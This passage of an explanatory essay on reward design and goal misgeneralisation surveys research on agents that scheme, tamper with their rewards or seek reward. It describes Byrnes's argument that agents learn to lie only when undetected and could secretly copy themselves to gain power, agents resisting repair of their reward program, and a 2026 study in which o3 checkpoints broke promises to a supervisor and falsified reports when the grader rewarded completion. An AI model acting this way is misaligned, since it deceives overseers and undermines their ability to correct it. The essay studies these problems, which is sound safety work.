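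In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) applies this to any reward function that depends only on outward behaviour or the state of the world, which covers almost all of them. A designer who penalises an AI system for lying can penalise only the lies that someone detects, so in practice the penalty is for getting caught. Byrnes argues that a capable agent will learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying, and will come to see undetected rule-breaking as good. It would then behave well while looking for chances to do serious harm, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet to gain money and power.

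Byrnes's argument depends on overseers missing some lies in training. If they caught every lie, "never lie" and "lie only when it is safe" would earn the same reward, like the two rules in CoinRun. Suppose the agent gains 2 points from a lie and loses 10 if it is caught. Lying then raises its expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers this threshold to 2%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. So "lie only when it is safe" earns more than "never lie" if the agent meets situations where the chance is below the threshold and can recognise them.

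Byrnes argues that training can favour "never lie" for its simplicity only when competing rules earn the same reward, and they don't if the agent has gained reward from undetected lies. Agents already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

Designers could also set traps, or honeypots, in which the agent seems to be unobserved but isn't. This is equivalent to moving the coin, because it separates lying from expecting to get caught. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would change what the agent wants, just as a prisoner punished for several failed escapes would still leave if a riot killed the guards and the gate stood open. But this analogy assumes much of what is in dispute, because the prisoner wanted freedom before the first punishment, and it is unclear whether training would give the agent such a desire at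 all.

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind *Goal Misgeneralization*, objected that AI systems helping to monitor the agent only have to be good enough that it can't exploit them systematically. Shah added that Byrnes seemed to assume that the agent's abilities would be flawless but its monitors' would not. Byrnes partly conceded this and toned down a passage claiming that small deceptions would grow smoothly into large ones. But Byrnes maintained that good monitors may stop an agent from escaping without stopping it from wanting to. Similarly, a child who enjoys climbing trees may want to go to space, and it is easy to keep the child on the ground but hard to remove the wish.

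Shah also argued that rewards cover a limited period, so training should encourage a secret bid for power only if it pays off within that period. Byrnes answered that people plan much further ahead than anything they have been rewarded for, and gave the example of a 10-year-old with a 30-year career plan. This answer assumes an agent that plans as people do, and Byrnes mainly has future systems of that kind in mind. Byrnes says the argument would apply to language models if their abilities came mostly from reinforcement learning rather than from their earlier training to predict text.

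As a solution, Byrnes proposes a reward that depends partly on what happens inside the agent, as human pride and guilt seem to. Another commenter pointed out that an agent might learn to fake the inner signs of honesty as well. Byrnes partly agreed and hasn't yet worked out which rewards of this kind would be safe.

The argument gives a good reason to expect some dishonesty wherever lying earns more reward and isn't always detected. Whether small undetected lies lead to a general wish for power depends on how the agent generalises, and CoinRun's designers couldn't predict this about their agent from the reward.

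### More varied training

The simplest remedy is to include training situations in which the goals differ. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In the world with monsters and shields, training episodes of 100 steps were long enough for the agent to spend time without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

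No standard percentage works everywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of such levels in three maze games. In two of them, agents trained on a fixed mixture needed about 10% before they reliably pursued the intended goal, and in the third about 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why a small share of levels with the cheese elsewhere may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels, and finding it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, while a perfect mouse averages 1. If training gets only within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may produce the mouse that always goes to the corner, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

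An alternative is to choose levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent actually gets. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it misses cheese elsewhere. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them, so levels with the cheese elsewhere are no longer rare in training. If this program always found the levels with the highest regret, and the agent came within 0.02 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, its return would also be within 0.02 of the best possible on any mixture of those levels.

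Agents trained this way pursued the cheese when only 1% of the original levels had it away from the corner. The strongest version worked in all three games even when the share was one in 100,000, but it needed a program to calculate the best possible return for every level. When the researchers instead estimated that return from the agent's past results, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

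The method also needs a reward that is right in the unusual levels, which the designer is least likely to have thought about. Someone has to design the training environment so that it can produce those levels. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurants for its user's meetings. Its developers could have included video calls in training, but only if it had occurred to them that people might stop going out.

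### Early stopping and prior knowledge

Stopping training early can limit the damage from a wrong reward, and it would have done so in the cases where longer training eventually lowered the true reward. It is less useful when the reward is right but the training fits more than one goal. If the developers of the tree-chopping agent had stopped when its reward first peaked, they would have kept an agent that destroys forests. The agent learned to chop sustainably only after more training in the treeless world it had made. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' games, much longer training made agents slightly more likely to learn the intended goal.

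Byrnes thinks it is too crude to stop all changes to an agent's goals at a fixed time. Training for too long can fit the goals to errors in the reward, but stopping too early leaves them dependent on what the agent happened to learn first. Brown and Young's results suggest that this early learning can last.

Something other than the reward, such as the network's design or its earlier training, has to resolve the remaining ambiguity. Designers can use this deliberately, for example by first training an agent to value the feature they care about. But Brown and Young's agents also kept early values that the second round of training didn't require.

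An agent can also get information from the new situation itself. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning on levels with the coin in new places, without getting rewards there, and went for the coin. Images of those levels can show that the coin and the end of the level are separate things, but not which one the designer meant, so the method still needs another basis for choosing between them.

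Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead keep several goals that fit its training and ask a person what to do when those goals would lead to different actions. In CoinRun, it would need to ask only when the coin was not at the end of the level. In a richer environment, many more goals would fit the same rewards, and an agent that acted only when all of them led to the same action might hardly ever act.

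## When an agent pursues the reward signal itself

Varying the coin's position across training levels can teach a CoinRun agent that running to the end isn't enough. But no level can rule out the goal "get as much reward as possible", because an agent with that goal goes for the coin wherever the code rewards it. Whatever the task and whatever its reward function measures, an agent that pursues the reward signal itself, and can work out what produces it, scores as well in training as an agent that pursues the task.

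Pursuing reward and pursuing the task lead to different behaviour when the agent can get reward without doing the task. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step in which a room is tidy, and it finds a way to make its reward counter show 1 whatever the state of the room. This discovery is useful to a robot whose goal is reward, but not to one whose goal is a tidy room. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that computes or delivers the reward, including the reward program, the sensors that feed it and any people whose judgements it uses. OpenAI's boat didn't tamper with anything, since it earned its points under the game's own rules.

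Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, also distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. The boat hacked its reward but didn't seek it, because it had no concept of a reward function. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. For example, a model that writes code might notice a way to cheat on its tests but do the work properly because it expects a grader to catch the cheating, so its developers would see the behaviour they wanted.

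### Agents that plan perfectly

An ideal reinforcement learning agent is defined as one that chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that such an agent's goal is reward, not the human goal behind it, so very intelligent agents of this kind would often pursue aims that conflict with people's. The designer links the two goals by arranging for reward to follow only from the right results, but an agent that can break this link can get more reward by doing so.

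In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau give an agent a "delusion box" that all its observations, including its reward, pass through. The agent writes the program that the box runs. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1, the maximum, and leave the other observations unchanged.

The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to having one, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box earns at least P per step on average. Not using it earns at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once

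P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 67% for an agent that expects to earn 0.5 honestly and about 91% for one that expects 0.9, so an agent that is doing well needs stronger evidence before it switches.

Giving the agent a different aim doesn't necessarily help. If its goal is to make a certain observation, such as a picture of a clean room, it can have the box show that picture. If it aims to predict its observations correctly, it can have the box output something perfectly predictable. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau compare, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because the box's output hides that environment. But an agent that seeks knowledge won't necessarily clean the room.

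Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box can earn 1 at every step for as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as a policy for survival alone. An agent that pursues only its reward signal might therefore still be dangerous to anyone who could switch it off. But Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. They also define their agents as maximisers from the start, so the results don't address Turner's doubt about whether training produces an agent that wants reward.

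Dewey's alternative was an agent that is uncertain about its values and learns them from evidence. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, this agent assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions and updates them according to what it has done and observed. It chooses the action a with the highest

Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h).

Here h is a possible future history and U is a possible utility function. The agent scores each future with every utility function and weights each score by how likely that function would be if that future happened.

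The essay illustrates this with a drone that can bring a customer a sandwich at work or at home. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 60% chance that the customer wants it at work, and a correct delivery is worth 1. Flying straight to the office has an expected value of 0.6. If the delay from asking first subtracts 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the drone asks. Such an agent would treat a reward signal as one more piece of evidence, and it would have no reason to forge the signal if it knew that forged signals carry no information.

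The designer has moved the problem from the reward to the evidence, because someone still has to write the rule for what counts as evidence. If the rule treats the address on the order form as the customer's wish, and the drone can edit the form, the drone can write "home" and deliver there. Under that rule, doing so is worth 1, which is more than the 0.9 from asking.

### Rewards from a faulty channel

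An agent can end up with a false reward without planning to. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider sensor errors and software bugs as well as deliberate interference. They add a corruption function, C, to the usual Markov decision process:

observed reward = C(state, true reward).

In a state where everything works, C returns the true reward. In a state with a broken sensor, it might return 1 regardless of the true reward. The agent sees only the observed reward, but the designer judges the agent by the true reward.

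Suppose a robot can spend its time in a kitchen, where it observes a reward of 1, or a hall, where it observes 0. Either these observations are correct, or a fault has reversed them and the true reward is 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall. The robot can't tell which, because it observes the same rewards in both cases. If it spends 70% of its time in the kitchen, its average true reward is 0.7 if the observations are correct and 0.3 if they are reversed. The best possible average is 1, so its regret is 0.3 or 0.7. Splitting its time equally gives a regret of 0.5 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less.

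Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. For any true reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is another that replaces each reward r with 1 − r, and some corruption makes the two look identical to the agent. The agent therefore loses under one function whatever true reward it gains under the other. More data doesn't help, because the agent observes the same rewards in both cases.

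Assuming that any corruption is possible is extreme, because a designer usually knows that most sensors work. But Everitt and colleagues find that traditional methods do badly even under strong simplifying assumptions. Suppose a robot is told that at most one of ten rooms has a faulty sensor, and it observes a reward of 1 in one room and 0.8 in the others. The room showing 1 may be the best room or the one with the faulty sensor, and visiting it again gives the same reading.

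The robot is stuck because its only evidence about a room comes from inside that room, where the fault is. It can escape if it also gets evidence from elsewhere, such as a person's demonstration or a supervisor who assesses the room from another place. If there are five separate reports on each room and at most two are wrong, the correct ones are always the majority. Such evidence can sometimes remove the problem completely, but it doesn't help if one fault affects all five reports or if the robot can influence them all.

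Everitt and colleagues also consider making the agent choose partly at random. For example, an agent might have 1,000 places to choose from. Ten have faulty sensors that show 1 although the true reward is 0, another 190 have sensors that correctly show 0.9, and the rest show less. An agent that goes to the highest reading gets a true reward of 0, while one that picks at random from the 200 highest readings gets 0.855 on average. Picking at random works here only because good places greatly outnumber faulty ones, and it gives up some reward when every sensor is correct.

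### Judging the future by the present reward function

The 2019 paper on reward tampering that introduced the grid of rocks and diamonds proposes a different remedy for agents that plan. An ordinary planner predicts how much reward it will receive from whatever reward function is running at the time. The proposed agent predicts future events and scores them with its current reward function.

Suppose the agent can either push three diamonds into the goal area, for a reward of 3 per step, or rewrite its reward program to output 100 per step. The ordinary planner rewrites the program because that yields more reward. The proposed agent scores both futures with its current program. Rewriting the program would leave the goal area empty and score 0, so the agent pushes the diamonds.

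The remedy makes the program harder to repair, though. Suppose the designer notices that the program ignores scratches and wants to add a penalty for them. With the penalty, the agent would work more carefully and deliver two unscratched diamonds in the time it now takes to deliver three scratched ones. That outcome is worth 2 instead of 3 under the present program, so an agent that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it. The paper's alternative is an agent that plans as if it would always follow its present program, even though it won't. Such an agent gains nothing by resisting the repair, but it also has no reason to protect its program from accidental changes.

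The proposal also doesn't protect the program's inputs. If the program counts diamonds in a camera image, painting a rock to look like a diamond raises the count under the present program too. One answer is to apply the reward function to the agent's model of the world instead of its camera image, so that a painted rock counts as a rock. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach, and compares it to a person who judges a choice by the health and relationships they care about now. ("Wireheading" means stimulating a reward directly, as rats did with electrodes in their brains in a 1954 experiment.) The agent needs an accurate model, but the essay argues that an agent without one has more basic problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

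With a neural network, the designer also has to find whatever in the network's learned model corresponds to a diamond and attach the reward to that. Many trained networks have no separate reward program for scoring their plans. Policy gradient only makes some actions more likely, so their designers have to find out by experiment what the network has come to pursue.

### What language models do when grader and developer disagree

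*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from Apollo Research's collaboration with OpenAI for reward-seeking. It measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, where "grader" means any process that scores the model's outputs. Telling the model what the grader rewards is unreliable, because the model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test and behave well for that reason.

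The researchers instead trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one version, the documents claimed that the grader rewards one style of Python code and that users prefer another. A second copy of the model got documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences. If the style is f, the measure is

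(rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't).

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The parties' preferences must conflict because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. Writing in the grader's style could then also have been an attempt to please users.

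To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by a gap of 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame weak training of that version, though its gaps had moved towards users compared with the original model's.

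They then studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions of conflict. The fourth party was EU law, which a coding model has little reason to care about. The tendency to follow the grader over each of the other three parties grew during training, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so it's unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the other three main sets.

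Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could then complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
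|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the documents in the first column didn't teach it to. The larger change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which nearly stopped the behaviour even though leadership supposedly wanted the task completed. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave similar results.

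Training that rewards exploits of faulty tests can have the same effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 this way. For one coding style on short tasks, Højmark and colleagues found that the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in Redwood's version and 2 in the original.

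These results count against any claim that trained models never act on predictions of what will be rewarded. They are compatible with Turner's narrower point that reward doesn't automatically become the goal, since the grader's preferences influenced the early checkpoint much less. They also don't show that o3 pursues reward for its own sake. A model might satisfy the grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself, and the measured result would be the same. The experiments tested whose preferences a model follows, not whether it would take over its reward process, as Ring and Orseau's agent would.

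The evidence comes from one run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on the documents might have altered more than the intended beliefs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on automatically checked answers. The failed replication may mean that Olmo's training produced no reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to get their documents to work, warn that a null result on a new model could also come from a poor set-up.

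Other evidence comes from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had internal representations of its grader and that suppressing them lowered the model's reward in training. So at least some of its success depended on those representations.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a pattern of thinking spreads during training to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected, and that its starting probability also matters. Reward-seeking is good at causing such behaviour, but so are other motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that focusing only on reward overlooks related motivations that are about as plausible or more so.

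In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for these pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

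*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, proposed the same hypothesis about variety and used a toy model to explore it. The model splits attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that rely on skills specific to the task. Suppose 1% of attempts reason about reward and succeed 70% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. With equal learning rates, a simplified version of the calculation gives these initial rates of change, measured in log-odds:

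reasoning about reward: 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.7 − 0.5) ≈ 0.002

task-specific skill: 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

The specific skill improves about 125 times as fast as reasoning about reward, because the agent uses it in nearly every attempt. It can close the gap in success before reasoning about reward becomes common.

If training spreads the same number of attempts over 1,000 environments, and the skill for one environment is useless in the others, each skill gets a thousandth of the practice and improves at a rate of about 0.00025. If reasoning about reward carries over to every environment, its rate stays at 0.002, which is eight times as fast. In this simplified calculation, halving the starting frequency of reasoning about reward doubles the number of environments required for it to improve faster than the separate skills.

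The result depends on reward-seeking having an advantage and transferring better than the alternatives. *Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as unrealistic, including the clean split between the two kinds of attempt. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers across environments, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied environments should also favour careful reading and sound planning because these skills transfer, and a model that has them may gain little from thinking about its grader.

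Designers can't simply avoid varied training environments, because variety is also the main remedy for agents that run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, since Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run. A direct test would compare runs that use the same amount of compute and differ only in how many kinds of environment they include.

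## Inferring the goal instead of taking the written reward literally

Dewey's value learner treats its reward as evidence about what people want, but someone has to write the rule for interpreting that evidence. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a rule for the case where the evidence is a reward function written by a designer. The robot assumes that the reward works well in the situations the designer had in mind, and doesn't take it literally in others.

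In the paper's example, a designer, again called Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, so her reward covers those, but the robot later comes across lava. A robot that takes the reward literally uses whatever value the code happens to produce for lava, and may drive in. People rarely interpret each other this literally. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" assumes that the others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

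### The lava example in numbers

The robot needs to know how likely Alice was to write a particular reward, given what she truly wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV).

V is the average return, measured by the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The number β represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at a high β she nearly always writes one of the best. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote.

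In one of the experiments, the written reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over four cells of dirt and the other over four cells of grass, and this reward sends the robot over the dirt. The robot considers two possibilities for what a cell of grass is truly worth to Alice, −0.2 or +0.4. The dirt route is better by 1.2 in the first case and worse by 1.2 in the second. If Alice could choose between only two rewards, one leading to each route, then at β = 1 the probability that she would write the one leading over the dirt is e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + 1), or about 77%, in the first case and 23% in the second. If the robot initially considered both cases equally likely, it is now 77% sure that Alice dislikes grass, and at β = 2 it would be 92% sure.

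Suppose lava is worth −10, 0 or +10, and the robot starts by giving each value a probability of one third. No route in training crosses lava, so V is the same in all three cases and the probabilities don't change. This holds even if Alice's code explicitly assigns 0 to lava, since −10 would have produced the same behaviour.

The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose it has ten steps and gets the target's reward for every step it spends there. A shortcut crosses one cell of dirt, one of lava and another of dirt, leaving seven steps on the target. A detour over five cells of dirt leaves five.

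| True value of lava | Return from the shortcut | Return from the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2.8 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| +10 | 17.2 | 5.5 |

The literal robot expects 7.2 from the shortcut and takes it. A robot that averages over the three possibilities does the same, because the average is also 7.2. Uncertainty about lava changes the robot's behavior only if the robot is also cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the detour. The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would also have gone around the red cell if that cell had been a pot of gold.

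This kind of caution also needs a reference point. If standing still counts as 0 under every possible reward, the robot moves only when moving is better under all of them, so it may never set off. Of the reference points the researchers compared, the average behaviour from training worked best, probably because the new maps looked much like the training maps.

In a harder version of the test, the robot had no lava detector. It received 50 sensor readings for each cell, and the researchers fitted the written reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. Because the examples included no lava, the reward for lava depended on how the fit happened to extrapolate. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one. Both did worse when a program first sorted every cell into one of the three known terrains, because the program could label a lava cell as a target before the robot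 could detect that it was unfamiliar.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the robot has to work out what it would have done under every reward that Alice might have written. A faster approximation borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then proceeds as if it had watched an expert behave that way β times.

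### One environment at a time

If a written reward is only evidence about the goal, a designer can write more than one. Tuning a single reward for many environments is frustrating because a change that fixes a robot's behaviour in one room often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment and had the computer infer a common reward from them.

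The separate rewards don't have to agree. Someone might give grass −0.2 on a map with grass and dirt, and −1 on a map with grass and gravel, where gravel gets −3. Both rewards fit a true reward that ranks dirt above grass and grass above gravel. Each reward counts only through the behaviour it produces on its own map, so averaging the two numbers for grass would make little sense.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 people on a simulated robot arm, which had to keep its distance from a vase, a table and a person's head and torso. Across the two studies, writing a separate reward for each training environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all of them, and participants rated it 84.6% easier. In new environments, the reward inferred from the separate ones led to 69.8% less regret than the single reward. Because the inference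 could account for part of this gain, the researchers also applied it to the single rewards, and separate rewards still did better.

The advantage depends on how the task is divided. It was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types per map, the trade-offs were trivial either way, and with all five, people again had to think about every type at once. The time saving was clear only with five environments, not with three, seven or nine.

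The designer also has to choose the environments, and one who doesn't think of lava won't include a map that has any. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the computer propose the next environment, choosing the one where the designer's new reward should remove the most uncertainty about the true reward. For the robot with three equally likely values for lava, a map without lava would provide no information about which value is correct. On the map with the shortcut, a competent designer's new reward would send the robot around the lava if its value is −10, and through it otherwise. Seeing that reward would provide, on average, about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify lava's value.

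He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution wrote rewards over four rounds. The rewards they wrote for environments chosen by the computer caused fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than those they wrote for random environments or the ones with the most crowded traffic. Crowded roads were less useful because the experts' earlier rewards often handled them already. In some of the most revealing scenes, the car broke no rule but narrowly missed another vehicle, which a person watching would notice even if it wasn't on a list of forbidden events.

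The method can only propose what its simulator can generate. If nobody has put lava in the simulator, the computer won't produce questions about it, and the robot must again rely on caution.

### Are designers that rational?

All of this rests on the assumption that people choose rewards for the behaviour those rewards produce, and that their mistakes are random and usually small. The faulty rewards that Booth and colleagues' experts wrote for Hungry Thirsty are a good test of that assumption.

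Inverse reward design could help with P23, whose reward works only when the food is close to the water. If the robot knew that P23 had only considered nearby food, it would treat the reward as evidence of what P23 wants in that layout and stay uncertain about others. The method would do badly with P25, whose reward favours drinking forever when the food is far away. If P25 wrote the reward with that layout in mind, the robot would wrongly conclude that P25 probably wanted an agent that drinks, since the reward suits that goal very well. It would be more confident in this conclusion if it assumed P25 was more competent.

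P25's mistake wasn't random either, since most of the experts graded states the same way. Collecting more reward functions doesn't cancel such errors out. If five rewards contain the same mistake, and each favours the wrong goal by 3 to 1, together they favour it by 243 to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer is simple and leaves out systematic errors, and they tested it only on simulated designers.

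The inference worked for the real people in Ratner and colleagues' study. They could move a slider, watch the route change and keep adjusting until it looked right, which is close to what the model assumes. The researchers also showed them the route to aim for, so the assumption seems reasonable for people who can see the behaviour and know what they want it to look like, but much weaker for people who reason about the numbers alone.

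The robot also can't infer the true reward unless that reward is among those it considers, and in these studies it considered only weighted sums of given features. If the robot described terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would give the right rewards for dirt, grass and lava, so no amount of evidence would lead it to the true reward.

### Choosing between clips

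If people are better at judging behaviour than at choosing reward values, they could judge behaviour instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. While the agent learns from rewards that a neural network, the reward model, computes, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each pair. The reward model keeps adjusting to fit the person's choices so far.

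To connect rewards with choices, the method adds up the model's rewards over each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and assumes that

P(the person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. If the rewards total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. If the person chooses the second, training lowers the rewards for what happened in the first clip and raises those for the second. People sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of responses were random, which keeps the predicted probability from going above 95%.

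Comparisons can't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. Adding 1, for example, changes both totals equally, so it changes no prediction. Yet in the four-cell corridor, adding 1 to every reward made the agent pace forever instead of leaving. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks because an episode that stops when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the goal. This also avoided the problem with constants, which make no difference when every episode has the same length.

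In their best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. It learned this from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. The researchers considered it unclear how to write a reward for this behavior. With 800 comparisons, another robot learned to run on one leg, and with about 1,300, a car in the Atari game Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic instead of passing it.

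For tasks that already had a reward function, the researchers hid it from the agent and used it only to measure the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary training. Atari was harder, but with 5,500 comparisons the agents improved in most of the seven games. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, the agent trained on human choices did better than a comparable agent trained on the game's own score, because people shaped the reward by giving credit for any progress towards passing a car, without having to think about potential functions.

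### Judging what nobody can specify

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this method into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In their approach, the reward model learns what to achieve, and the agent separately learns how to achieve it. Their case depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, a round trip through a large network that visits every point exactly once is hard to find but easy to check. The assumption fails when the task is only to answer yes or no, because judging the answer is as hard as giving it, but asking for an explanation too can make evaluation the easier task again.

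Gran Turismo's stewards illustrate this argument, since they could judge collisions that Sony AI's designers couldn't write a rule for. The designers had too few labelled collisions to train a program to judge them instead, but Christiano and colleagues' method produces new examples as it runs, because people keep judging the agent's current behaviour.

Some outcomes are too hard for people to judge unaided, such as a long piece of machine code or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. Leike and colleagues suggest training assistants to help, also using reward models. To assess a novel, one assistant might summarise the plot while another checks the grammar. They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would add up from one level to the next. They also warn that if the assistants neglect some aspect of the outcome, the next agent may change it in any way, as in the broken vase example.

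### What a reward model doesn't fix

With a reward model, the designer doesn't have to code a concept, choose weights by hand or foresee every situation before training starts. But a reward model doesn't change what rewards can express. Suppose Alice compares pairs of painted doors and always prefers a matching pair. If the reward model sees one door at a time, it can do no better than give every colour the same reward and predict each choice at 50%. A model that sees the whole episode could learn her preference, so memory is the remedy here too.

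People can also judge only what they see. The standard robot tasks penalize large joint torques, but Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty because viewers can't see torque in a video. A handcrafted reward can use torque values directly from the simulator. Anyone can also read a handcrafted reward, such as OpenAI Five's table, whereas a neural network's parameters give little idea of what it rewards.

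A reward model is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they rallied endlessly. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result by Ibarz and others, who froze a finished reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on.

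Collecting comparisons throughout training helps, because people then see the agent's new tricks and can mark them down. But they have to recognise the tricks, and two seconds of an endless rally may look like good play. Leike and colleagues say this kind of exploitation may be the greatest weakness of their approach. In the 2026 tests, o3 increasingly put its grader's supposed preferences ahead of other people's as training went on. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader doesn't have to find the grader's errors by chance. Even a perfect reward model wouldn't rule out goal misgeneralisation, since the agent learns only from the rewards it receives.

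### Measured signals and a user's guidance

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that having an expert approve or reject an agent's proposals before anyone tries them limits the agent, because it can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They want rewards to come from the consequences of the agent's actions instead. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Other consequences can be measured, such as exam results, heart rate or the strength of a new material.

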